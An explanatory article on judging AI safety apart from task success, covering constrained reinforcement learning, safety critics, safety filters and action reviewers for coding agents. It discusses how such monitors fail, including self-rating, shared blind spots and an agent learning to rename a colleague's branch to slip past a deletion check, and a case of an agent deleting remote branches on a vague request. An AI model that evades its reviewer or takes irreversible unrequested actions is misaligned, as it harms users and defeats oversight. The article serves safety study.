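# Separate safety judges: who measures whether an AI system is safe when task success is scored apart

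## What is separated when safety is judged apart from the task

Many AI systems use one signal to measure how well they do a task and another to measure how safely they do it. A robot in training may earn points for reaching a target and receive a separately counted penalty for each collision. For language models, the safety measurement usually comes from a second model, which labels an answer harmful or harmless, or allows or denies an action before it takes effect. A *safety judge* is any component that scores or rules on safety apart from success at the task. The *task model* is the system being judged, which chooses the actions or writes the answers. Safety judges are now part of everyday software. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a reviewing model checks the riskier actions of the company's coding agent unless the user chooses otherwise.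 *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer for OpenAI's Codex.

A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A coding agent is a language model plus the software that lets it read files and run commands. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. A branch is a separate line of work within a project's code. Programmers keep some branches on their own machines and others on a remote server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the remote branches, picked out those whose names fitted a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which adapts the case from the company's internal incident log, says a reviewer should block the command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible,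 and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

Suppose the developer trained this agent by rewarding it for finishing what users ask, and a second model decides whether the agent may delete remote branches.

### Rewards and verdicts

A *policy* is the rule the task model follows in choosing actions. Formally, it assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. Given that request and that list of branches, for example, it might assign a 70% chance to deleting and a 30% chance to asking first. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts the policy by trial and error. The task model tries something and receives a number, the *task reward*, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. Effects on colleagues, including lost work, influence this process only if the reward includes them.

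The safety judge in the example is a *classifier*, a model that sorts its inputs into categories, here "allow" and "block". Many classifiers score how dangerous an input looks and block it if the score reaches a set *threshold*. A *miss* is harm that the judge allows, and a *false alarm* is harmless behaviour that it blocks. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 harmless commands and 20 harmful ones in a week, and the judge blocks 5 of the harmless commands and allows 3 of the harmful ones. Its false-alarm rate is 0.5% and its miss rate is 15%. More than 99% of its verdicts are correct, but that figure is of little use because harmful commands are so rare that the misses barely affect it. Lowering the threshold would reduce misses but increase false alarms.

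### A budget in place of a penalty

If a designer replaces the second signal with a penalty subtracted from the task reward whenever the agent destroys something, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced simulated test environments for robots, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision, so reckless driving is profitable if the pay is high enough.

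The same arithmetic applies to branches. Suppose a finished task earns 10 points. If the agent stops to ask which branches the user means, half of all users never answer, so asking earns 5 points on average. If it deletes everything that looks old, it always finishes, but in 3 sessions out of 10 it destroys work that somebody needed. With a penalty of 10 points for destroyed work, deleting earns 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 7 points on average, more than asking. Asking scores higher only if the penalty exceeds 16.7 points, and the designer can't calculate that minimum without knowing beforehand how often users reply and how often deletions go wrong. If the reward for finishing doubles, that minimum doubles too.

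*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), the paper behind Safety Gym, states that there is no way to convert a desired level of safety into the correct penalty and check it before training starts. If the penalty is too small, the agent remains unsafe, and if it is too severe, the agent may not learn anything. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the same two failures.

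A single score is also hard to interpret. The reckless agent above averages 7 points, and so would a careful one that finished 70% of its tasks and harmed nobody. Scoring task success and harm separately shows the difference, because the reckless agent averages 10 points and 0.3 harmful sessions while the careful one averages 7 points and none.

Constrained reinforcement learning asks the designer how much harm is acceptable, and leaves the size of the penalty to the algorithm. Its standard formulation is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which Ray and colleagues credit to the work of Eitan Altman (1999). Reviews of the field such as *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) still build on it. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its possible states, the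 actions open to the agent, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. ("Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier.) The constrained version adds a *cost*, a second number for each step that says how much the step broke a safety rule, and a *budget* $d$, which some papers call a threshold or limit. The problem is then to find the policy $\pi$ that achieves

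$$\max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d .$$

Here $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected task reward, which is the total reward the policy earns in a run, averaged over many runs. $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected cost, computed in the same way. Many versions also multiply later rewards and costs by a discount factor so that they count for less. A designer who cares about several kinds of harm can define several costs, each with its own budget.

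Let each session that destroys needed work cost 1, and set the budget at 0.01, or one such session in a hundred. Deleting without asking has an expected cost of 0.3. That is thirty times the budget, and no reward for finishing, however large, makes it permissible as a regular habit. The best policy under the constraint does not always ask, though. In one session out of thirty, picked at random, it deletes without asking. This uses up the budget exactly and lifts the average reward from 5 to about 5.17. A budget above zero permits some harm, and an optimiser will use the permission whenever harm helps with the task. (In practice many algorithms look for such a policy by raising and lowering a penalty as training goes on; the adjustable penalty is a Lagrange multiplier.)

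The constraint limits an average, which can conceal how the harm is spread. If the cost counts lost branches, an expected cost of 0.01 per session fits both an agent that loses one branch in every hundred sessions and an agent that wipes out a hundred branches in one session out of ten thousand. Ray and colleagues mention stricter variants, such as a cap on the probability that the total cost passes a given level, or on the average cost over the worst fraction of runs. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a limit on the whole run from a limit at every step. They think the whole-run limit suits quantities like energy consumption, while preventing accidents and damage requires the limit at each step.

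### Signal, judge and authority

The formula above separates only the *signal*, by replacing one number with two. People who call a safety check "separate" may mean this, but they may also mean that a different component computes the second number, which separates the *judge*, or that somebody other than the task model decides what to do about the result, which separates the *authority*. A system can have one of these separations without the others.

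Safety Gym scores safety separately from the task but separates little else. The same simulation produces both scores, so there is no second observer who might see the scene differently. When the robot runs into clutter, a red warning light flashes and the safety cost rises, but nobody stops the run. The training algorithm determines whether that cost has any effect. Ray and colleagues tested some algorithms that ignore it by design, to show that doing the task well does not automatically produce safe behaviour.

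OpenHands, an open-source toolkit for building coding agents, has a separate safety signal and a separate authority, but no separate judge. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) describes an analyser that rates each proposed action as low, medium, high or unknown risk, and a separate confirmation policy that determines from the rating whether the user must approve the action. The built-in analyser adds a risk field to the tool call, the structured request in which the agent proposes an action, so in effect the agent rates its own actions. An agent that has misread "old branches" to include a colleague's unfinished work will probably rate the deletion on the same misreading, and then the user is never asked to approve it. Developers can plug in a different analyser, which would fix this weakness without changing the confirmation policy.

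Claude Code has an example of the reverse case, a separate judge without authority. The main agent can hand part of a job to a helper agent, and a classifier reviews the helper's finished work. If the classifier flags the work, the main agent still receives the helper's report, with a security warning at the top, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*. The main agent then determines what happens next. Claude Code does separate authority for commands like the branch deletion, which the classifier can block before they run. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, an interactive session goes back to asking the user.

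Each separation addresses a different failure. Scoring safety separately prevents task gains from offsetting harm in a combined total. Correcting a misreading shared by the task model and the judge requires using a different model as the judge. Even a perfectly accurate judge can't protect anyone's branches if the task model can ignore its verdict and continue.

### The people behind a verdict

Judging safety separately involves four roles: writing the rule (for instance, that an agent must not delete anything the user did not name), building the judge that applies it, setting the threshold or the budget, and testing how often the judge gets it wrong. One company may do all of this, or different people may do each part. The four roles are easy to overlook when a product shows only an "allow" or a "block".

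In Claude Code they are partly divided. Anthropic built the reviewer and wrote the fixed part of its instructions and a default list of things to block. Customers can name the servers they trust and add rules and exceptions, but they cannot change the number of blocks after which the user takes over. Anthropic ran many of the tests itself. It also brought in Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test the reviewer on a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to and so could not tune against.

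A constrained decision process involves the same jobs, with the cost function as the rule and the budget as a number that a person picked. Critics therefore object that the approach moves the hard problem instead of solving it, since a badly written cost function yields an unsafe agent just as a badly written reward does. If the cost counts only deletions on the main server, an agent that stays within budget may still wipe the backup. Ray and colleagues reply that developers can learn costs from human data, as they already do with rewards, and that a list of "don'ts" should carry over from one task to the next better than a list of "dos". A rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another. The reply is plausible, but they offered it as a conjecture, and OpenAI listed safe transfer between tasks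 as an open problem when it released the benchmark.

### Four grounds for doubt

Even when signal, judge and authority are all separate, the judge may be less independent than it looks. A judge that shares training data or a maker with the task model may make mistakes on the same inputs. If both models have learned to treat "clean up" as permission to delete, the result would be a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause makes several safeguards fail together. The judge and the task model can even be the same model. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model running the session may do the reviewing when the usual reviewing model is unavailable.

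A company that sells a coding agent hears about false alarms quickly, from customers whose work has stopped, but it may learn of a miss only weeks later, or never. This gives whoever sets the alarm threshold an incentive to set it high.

A judge can also have *blind spots*, kinds of harm that it systematically passes. These often result from what the judge receives as input. Anthropic removes the output of commands from what its reviewer reads, so that hostile text in a file or web page cannot sway the verdict. Anthropic accepts the drawback that if an agent acts on a computing job the user never named, the reviewer cannot determine whether the agent looked up the name or invented it. Running the same judge again would not help, since the same information would be missing.

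Once the judge's verdicts feed back into training, the agent can learn to game them. If every block lowers the agent's reward, training favours whatever gets past the judge. Asking the user first would get past it, but if the judge checks only for deletions, so would renaming a colleague's branch to something nobody will look for. The count of blocked commands falls in both cases.

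## Safety as a constraint in reinforcement learning

The constrained formulation defines the best policy but does not provide a way to find it. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes a single number, so the usual method still subtracts a penalty for cost from the task reward. An algorithm sets the size of the penalty and adjusts it whenever the measured cost is above or below the budget.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

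The method works on a formula called the Lagrangian, which joins the expected task reward $J_r$, the expected cost $J_c$ and the budget $d$:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$, which is never negative, is the price of one unit of cost. Training repeats two steps. The algorithm holds $\lambda$ fixed and improves the policy $\pi$ on the combined score. It then runs the new policy, measures the average cost $\hat J_c$, and updates the multiplier:

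$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_c - d)\bigr).$$

The multiplier rises when the measured cost exceeds the budget, so the next round of training penalises costly behaviour more heavily. It falls when the cost is under the budget, so the task reward counts for more. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the multiplier changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint.

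Suppose a robot has only two policies. Policy A earns 10 points a run and causes 4 collisions, while policy B earns 6 points and never collides. The limit is 1 collision per run on average, and the robot may pick a policy at random before each run. Using A a quarter of the time causes 0.25 × 4 = 1 collision per run, which just meets the limit, and earns 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7 points. No other mix within the limit earns as much.

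The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at 0, with a step size of 0.1. A scores 10 − 4$\lambda$ and B scores 6, so the algorithm picks A at first. A is 3 collisions over budget, so each round raises $\lambda$ by 0.3. After four rounds $\lambda$ is 1.2, A scores only 5.2, and the algorithm switches to B. B is 1 collision under budget, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.1 a round until A scores higher again. If ties go to B, the algorithm from then on picks A once in every four rounds. On average, the robot then earns 7 points and has 1 collision per round, which is the best average possible within the budget, although no single round achieves it.

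Neural networks can't switch policies in one round, and the delay makes the swings larger. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that had to divide its time between several places. In a training run of 400,000 short trials, the policy changed about 8,000 trials after the multiplier passed the point where it should have, and the multiplier kept rising in the meantime. The multiplier can also lag behind the policy, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this lag as the root cause of the oscillation. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a multiplier that reacts too slowly lets the policy violate the constraint, and one that reacts too aggressively makes the policy overcautious.

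The basic Lagrangian update can overshoot, as a thermostat can, because it responds only to the excess cost that has built up over time. In 2020 Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel added one term for the present excess and another for how fast the cost is changing, which turns the update into a PID controller, a type widely used in industrial machinery. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates and compensates for outside disturbances, and shows that the basic and PID updates are special cases of this controller. The tests so far were in simulation.

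In 2017, Achiam and colleagues introduced Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the first method for deep networks with a guarantee of nearly satisfying the constraint at every update. CPO keeps each new policy close to the previous one and recalculates the penalty at each update, whereas Lagrangian methods adjust a penalty carried over from the previous update. Two years later, Ray and two colleagues, including Achiam, built Safety Gym and found that CPO did worse than Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms. OpenAI remarked that this overturned an earlier result in the field. Mhamed and Gu (2023) point out in *SCPO* that approximations and sampling errors in CPO's updates can hurt its performance in practice.

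### Whether a constraint is only another reward term

One objection is that if the algorithm ends up maximising reward minus a penalty, the constraint looks like an ordinary reward term with an added method for choosing its weight. This objection draws on the *reward hypothesis* of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which holds that maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward can capture every goal and purpose.

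The two-policy robot is a counterexample, at least for a fixed weight. With any penalty below 1 point per collision, A scores higher than B, so the robot always uses A. With any penalty above 1, it always uses B. At exactly 1, A, B and every mixture of them score 6, so the penalty gives no reason to use A a quarter of the time instead of always or never. The same problem arises with other numbers, because any score that averages over runs gives a mixture a value between those of its policies. The mixture can tie with the better policy but never beat it. Under the constraint, using A a quarter of the time is better than using either policy alone, because A alone violates the constraint and B alone earns only 6.

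The same difficulty arises in larger problems. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas a constrained one may have only randomised ones. In that case, even the right multiplier does not identify the right policy. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) prove more generally that a fixed reward for each situation and action cannot, in general, express goals that depend on how often the agent visits each situation, which include constrained problems. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to state in full the requirements on goals under which the hypothesis is true.

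A single reward can work when the optimum isn't a mixture of policies, which is often the case. If the robot's budget were 0, for example, B would be the best policy and any penalty above 1 would select it. But the designer would still need to know that the penalty must exceed 1, and nobody can calculate that threshold before training.

The other reply is to let the reward depend on more than the present situation. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show the agent the current multiplier and train it to respond well to every value. The multiplier keeps changing in use, and the agent switches behaviour in response. The agent maximises a single combined reward, but that reward changes with a running record of how far the measured cost has strayed from the budget. The method therefore still needs a separate measurement of cost, even after training ends.

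Using one number also loses the idea of *safe enough*. Ray and colleagues argue that most safety requirements have a saturation point, below which further reductions don't make the system usefully safer. The budget marks that point. With a fixed penalty, going from 1 collision to 0 improves the score as much as going from 4 to 3.

The mixed policy has practical drawbacks. If the designer stops training at an arbitrary round and ships the current policy, there is a one in four chance that it will be A, which uses four times the budget. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* recommends changing the policy much more slowly than the multiplier, so that the policy can settle on the mixture. In its simulation of one situation and two actions, only the slowly changing quantity settled, but according to the post, most published methods change the multiplier more slowly. Even when the policy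 is the slower of the two, the post describes the oscillation as worrying for such a simple case. It also notes that randomising can be hard to justify to the people affected. If a manufacturer's car drove recklessly on a randomly chosen quarter of its trips, a proof that this was optimal would probably not help the manufacturer in court.

### A cost that reads low

Now suppose the robot's bumper sensor registers only half of its collisions, so that A's measured cost is 2 instead of 4. The algorithm can now use A half the time, because the measured cost is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is exactly the budget. The true cost is 0.5 × 4 = 2, twice the budget.

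The sensor's readings do not reveal the error. The task reward has risen from 7 to 8, which looks like progress. The multiplier now hovers around 2 instead of 1, but a designer who never knew the correct value would not recognize this as a warning. Setting the budget at 0.5 would bring the true cost back to 1, but only someone who already knew the sensor was faulty would think to do so. If the sensor registered only a quarter of the collisions, A would appear to meet the budget by itself, and the robot would always use it.

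The Lagrangian method guarantees at best that the measured cost stays near the budget, and any gap in the measurement leads to real harm. In this respect, a separate safety signal is no more reliable than a reward. It makes explicit how much harm the designer will tolerate, but that limit applies only to the harm the sensor measures.

### Predicting the cost of an action

When safety is measured by counting collisions, the algorithm learns too late that something went wrong. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the kerb. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash. The earlier actions that made the crash unavoidable received no penalty when they were taken.

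A *safety critic* is a learned estimate of the future cost that will follow an action. For an action $a$ in situation $s$, the estimate should satisfy the Bellman equation

$$Q_c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_c(s',a')\bigr],$$

where $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost, $s'$ is the next situation, $a'$ is the action the policy picks there, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In words, the cost ahead equals the cost now plus the discounted cost ahead from the next step. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, train a neural network to make the two sides agree by minimising the squared difference between them over recorded experience. If a collision costs 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the action that causes it gets an estimate of 1. After enough training, the action one step earlier gets 0.9 and the one before that 0.81, provided the collision was by then certain. Violations thus teach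 the critic about the steps that lead up to them.

As the policy improves, violations become rare, and a critic trained almost entirely on safe steps may lose its ability to recognize unsafe ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) addresses this by storing safe and unsafe experience separately and drawing a fixed proportion from each. Its critic predicts the probability of staying safe over a set number of future steps instead of a total cost.

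The simplest use of a critic is to supply the cost term in the Lagrangian, so that each policy update weighs predicted harm against predicted reward. A critic can also veto actions. In the conservative safety critics that Homanga Bharadhwaj and colleagues introduced in 2020, the system draws another action whenever the predicted risk of the first is too high, and repeats this until it finds one that is safe enough. (Safety filters take the veto further and supply a replacement action.)

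Zhang and Guo instead multiply the reward by a weight that depends on the cost so far plus the predicted future cost. The weight is close to 1 while this total is well below the budget, and falls steeply as the total nears it. With a budget of 25 and their illustrative settings, a total of 20 leaves the reward almost unchanged, 24 cuts it by a third, 25 reduces it to zero, and 26 turns it into a penalty twice its size. The method relies on rewards being positive, since a negative weight on a negative reward would reward the agent for a violation.

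Mhamed and Gu multiply the reward by the predicted probability that the whole run will be safe, but they found that a risky action can still score highest if its reward is large enough. In their example, a high-reward action breaks the rule half the time. It scored 180 points above the safe alternative before reweighting and still led by 80 after losing half its value. They therefore raise the probability to a high power, which leaves almost no reward for any action that isn't nearly certain to be safe. They also suggest having the critic rate everything as unsafe until experience shows otherwise.

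### Why the safest-looking action is underestimated

Every critic makes errors, and a policy that searches for low predicted cost will tend to select actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Suppose ten actions each have a true future cost of 3, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the ten errors is on average about −1.54, so the action that looks safest has an estimated cost of about 1.5, half its true cost. The underestimate grows as the policy searches more actions, reaching about 2.5 with a hundred.

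The Bellman equation then passes the error back to earlier steps, because the estimate for one step includes the estimate for the next. Underestimating the danger of a region therefore also makes the states that lead to it seem safer than they are.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, tested whether this happens in practice. They paused the training of CPO and the PID version of the Lagrangian method at various points and ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes to measure its true average cost. In several simulated tasks, the critics' estimates were consistently and significantly too low. Since both kinds of algorithm showed the bias, a better rule for adjusting the multiplier would not remove it.

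Reward critics overestimate, whereas cost critics underestimate, but the consequences differ. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) points out that errors in predicted reward do no harm as long as the actions keep their order, since the policy depends only on which action ranks highest. The cost estimate itself has to be accurate because the algorithm compares it with a budget. If every cost estimate is 2 too low, the actions are still ranked correctly, but the policy can exceed the budget.

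### Correcting the critic, and the price in task performance

Gao and colleagues tested the obvious remedy of raising all cost estimates by a fixed amount, using constants of 3, 5 and 15. The policies did worse at their tasks, and the constant of 5 led to more violations than the constant of 3. Their own method stores recent unsafe situations in a memory and adds a cost to any new situation that resembles them. It compares the resulting estimates with observed costs and reduces the added cost when the estimates are too high. The experiments used Safety Gym navigation tasks and simulated running robots, with a cost budget of 25 and six repetitions of each experiment. The method sharply reduced violations, and its task performance was similar to or better than that of the alternatives. On the running tasks, it stayed within the budget throughout training.

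This corrects the critic but does not change how the cost is measured. Gao and colleagues note that their simulator supplies the cost of each step without noise, which a real deployment may not. For the robot with the faulty bumper, a perfect critic would predict the same 2 collisions from policy A that the sensor reports.

Another remedy is to train several critics and trust the more pessimistic ones. *Don't Trade Off Safety* estimates cost at the upper end of the range on which a group of critics agrees, although fewer policies then meet the cost limit. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four critics and uses the highest estimate, so that one low outlier can't get an action approved. In the ten-action example, if the four critics' errors are independent, the estimate for the action that looks safest is correct on average. In practice, however,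 an action judged by itself, rather than selected from several, now looks about one standard deviation too dangerous. Critics that learn from the same experience also tend to err together, which makes the highest of four estimates little better than a single one.

Too much pessimism can also hinder learning. A policy improves by following the slope of the critic's estimates towards lower cost, and a critic that raises every estimate may flatten the slope until all directions look equally bad. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to limit pessimism to where it is needed. The method computes how much each piece of experience would shift the critic's parameters, treats a large shift as a sign of uncertainty, and doubles the resulting weight where the predicted cost is above average. It then trains the critic to move its most uncertain estimates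 towards its confident estimates for similar cases. In one navigation task, the error in the slope was 0.10 with this method, compared with 0.58 for a plain critic and 1.95 for a conservative one.

The table gives average reward and average cost for four of the six tasks Bethell and colleagues used to test the methods. In the first three, simulated cars drive to goals or press buttons among hazards. In HalfCheetah, a robot runs under a speed limit.

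| Task | No safety critic | Plain critic | Conservative critic | Uncertainty-aware critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal2 | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

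On CarButton2, the plain critic cut the cost by 61% but lost two thirds of the reward, while the uncertainty-aware critic cut the cost by 39% and lost no reward. That is a better trade-off, but other critics had lower costs on both button tasks. On HalfCheetah, the uncertainty-aware critic nearly eliminated violations but lost a third of the reward, and a version without the retraining step earned a reward of 6.64 at a cost of 0.62. Costs on the car tasks varied by roughly 1.3 to 4.5 points around these averages, so the smaller differences may be noise. The headline figure of about 40% fewer violations matches the comparison with no safety critic.

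An agent can also keep its cost low without completing its task. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that several competing methods did this by lingering in safe but useless regions.

### Rare disasters within the budget

The constraint applies to an average, so even with a correct meter and a correct critic, the coding agent that deletes a hundred branches in one session out of ten thousand would still satisfy it.

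Suppose the robot had a third policy, C, which earns 10 points in every run. It harms nothing in 9,999 runs out of 10,000, but in the remaining one it does as much damage as 10,000 collisions. Its expected cost is 1, so it satisfies the constraint, and it earns more than the mixture of A and B, which earns 7 points. A constrained optimiser should therefore prefer C. Training would probably not reveal the problem. A batch of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of containing no disaster, and the measured cost is then 0 and the multiplier falls. The 1,000 episodes that Gao and colleagues used to establish true costs would usually contain no disaster either.

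Setting the budget close to zero would rule out policy C in principle, but Zhang and colleagues report that agents under such a tight limit on the whole run often stop improving or exceed it anyway. They instead require the critic's estimate to stay below a small limit in every situation the agent reaches. If the estimate is right, this keeps the expected cost low at each step over a fixed horizon, but it still limits only the expected cost.

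*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) replaces the running total with a safety value that depends on the most dangerous moment ahead. It caps the task value at the safety value, so extra reward can't compensate for danger. In theory, the policy is safe at all times once learning has converged, and in simulation tests it had almost no violations. The policy is also trained against an adversary that chooses the worst disturbance it can find. Such an adversary should discover a one-in-10,000 failure much sooner than random trials would, provided the simulator can produce that failure.

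## Filters that override unsafe actions

A budget limits only average harm, so it can permit a rare disaster. A *safety filter* is meant to prevent every failure, so it checks where each proposed action could lead. If the task model proposes an action that might lead to failure, the filter carries out a safe one instead.

### The last moment to brake

A filter's designer starts with the *failure set*, the situations that must never occur. For a car heading towards a wall, these are the situations in which it has hit the wall. Checking only whether the next action enters the failure set would come too late, because a car one metre from the wall may be moving too fast to stop.

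Suppose a car is heading towards a wall with no room to steer and can brake at 5 m/s² at most. At a speed of $v$ metres per second it needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop, which is 10 metres at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and 40 metres at 20 m/s. If it is travelling at 20 m/s and is 30 metres from the wall, it has not crashed yet, but it will hit the wall at 10 m/s even with the brakes fully on. The filter must therefore keep the car within the set of all states from which some course of action avoids failure for ever, which control engineers call the maximal controlled-invariant safe set. For the car, this set contains every state in which the distance to the wall is at least $v^2/10$.

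One way to find this set is to compute a safety value for each state $s$:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ g(s_t).$$

The margin $g$ measures the distance to failure and is negative inside the failure set. The safety value $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the car would reach from state $s$ with the best possible driving, and the safe set contains the states where $V(s)$ is zero or more. At distance $D$ from the wall and speed $v$, the car's safety value is $D - v^2/10$, which is −10 metres in the case above where the car cannot stop in time.

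A *perfect filter* leaves an action unchanged if it keeps the system in the safe set, and otherwise substitutes one that does. Say the car is travelling at 10 m/s, 16 metres from the wall, and its controller chooses an action every half second. Holding the speed would leave 11 metres, one more than the braking distance, so the filter allows it. Accelerating at 4 m/s² would leave 10.5 metres at a speed that needs 14.4 metres to stop, so the filter would brake instead. If the car holds its speed and the controller then chooses to hold it again, the filter brakes, and the car stops a metre from the wall. A rule against driving within 40 metres of any wall would also prevent this crash, but it would make it impossible to park near a wall.

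*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes three common designs. Reachability methods compute the safe set in advance. Predictive filters simulate the future at every step to check that a safe plan remains. Control barrier functions limit how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe set, so the car slows down gradually instead of braking hard at the last moment. A related device, the *shield*, works on a simplified model with a finite number of states, such as a grid laid over the road.

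### Why a filter need not lower the task score

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter need not make a policy worse at its task, though many researchers assume that overriding a policy does. The designer trains the task policy on task reward alone, in an environment where every action passes through the filter, and then deploys the policy with the same filter. As training nears the optimum, the filtered policy's long-run reward approaches that of the best policy that never fails.

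The proof appears in the longer 2025 version of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. It treats the filter as part of the environment, so pressing the accelerator near the wall makes the car brake. As long as the filter never changes, this altered environment is an ordinary Markov decision process, and an algorithm that converges on such processes also converges here, given the usual conditions on exploration and step size.

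The filter ensures that every executed action is safe, whatever the policy proposes, and the policy can have any safe action executed by proposing it. Choosing the best proposal with the filter is therefore equivalent to choosing the best safe action without it, and the highest achievable return is the same in both cases.

The filter also excludes no truly safe policy. Outside the safe set, no policy is guaranteed to avoid failure, so a policy that sometimes leaves the set has some chance of failing. At deployment, the same filter turns the same proposals into the same actions, so the policy keeps the return it achieved in training.

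The theorem compares the filtered policy only with other policies that never fail. The robot that could mix a reckless policy with a careful one earned 7 points under a budget of one collision per run. With no collisions allowed, it can earn only the careful policy's 6 points, whatever filter it uses. The theorem also doesn't establish how long training will take.

### A simulated car with no violations

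Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In the Goal task, the car drove to a target among pillars, and in the Circle task, it circled as fast as possible inside a square wall. Calculating the safe set exactly becomes impractical beyond about six continuous dimensions, and the car's observations had 72 in Goal and 40 in Circle. They therefore trained a neural network to approximate the safety value, along with a fallback policy meant only to keep the car safe.

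One filter relied on the network's estimate. The other simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allowed the action only if the car would nearly stop, which is safe in these tasks. The comparison methods were CPO (the constrained method described earlier) and soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm whose only safety measure was to end a run after a violation.

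With the simulating filter, the car committed no violations in five repetitions of each task, during 100,000 training steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle. With the network-based filter, it committed some, but fewer than with either comparison method. Final task scores with both filters were at least as high as with the comparison methods. On Circle, the simulating filter also produced the fastest learning and the highest score, probably because an unfiltered car learning to drive fast near a wall spends much of its training crashing. CPO scored much lower on Goal at first, but caught up when the researchers trained it to convergence.

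The violation count covers only the training of the task policy. The safety policy behind the filters was trained separately for two million steps, twenty times the length of the Goal comparison. The simulating filter's guarantee holds only if the simulated future matches what the car then does. A benchmark can provide an exact simulation, but a car on a road has only an approximate model.

### Where the guarantee stops

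The theorem assumes that the failure set is correct, the filter is perfect and stays fixed, training runs start in safe states, and deployment uses the same filter. If the designer lists hitting the wall as a failure but omits hitting the cyclist in front of it, the filter won't stop the car from hitting the cyclist, even though the proof remains valid. If the designer lists too many failures, the filter blocks harmless actions and lowers the best achievable score.

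A filter can also misjudge which states are safe. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the car needs 20 metres to stop from 10 m/s. A filter designed for dry roads still starts braking only 11 metres from the wall, and the car hits it at 6.7 m/s. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a filter needs up-to-date estimates of the system's state with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when its calculation fails. *FAITH* (2026), which also trains a task policy through a learned filter, states that its theoretical result is not guaranteed to hold for the deployed controller because the filter only approximates the ideal one.

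Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, used a safety filter on a small drone. The filter needed a bound on the difference between the drone's predicted and actual flight. The largest error they measured was 0.127, but because there were many outliers, they set the bound at 0.052, the average plus three standard deviations. The filter therefore did not account for the worst errors they had observed.

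If the filter changes during training, as it does in *FAITH*, the task policy's environment keeps changing and the convergence argument no longer applies. Other agents can also change the environment by adapting to the policy. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend the theorem to two-player games in which each player has a perfect filter. They prove that at equilibrium neither player can gain by switching to another safe strategy. In simulated matches between four-legged robots trying to reach each other's touchdown line, their method had a higher win rate than eight alternatives. A perfect filter of this kind keeps a robot safe even against a reckless opponent, but the equilibrium result assumes that both sides play safely.

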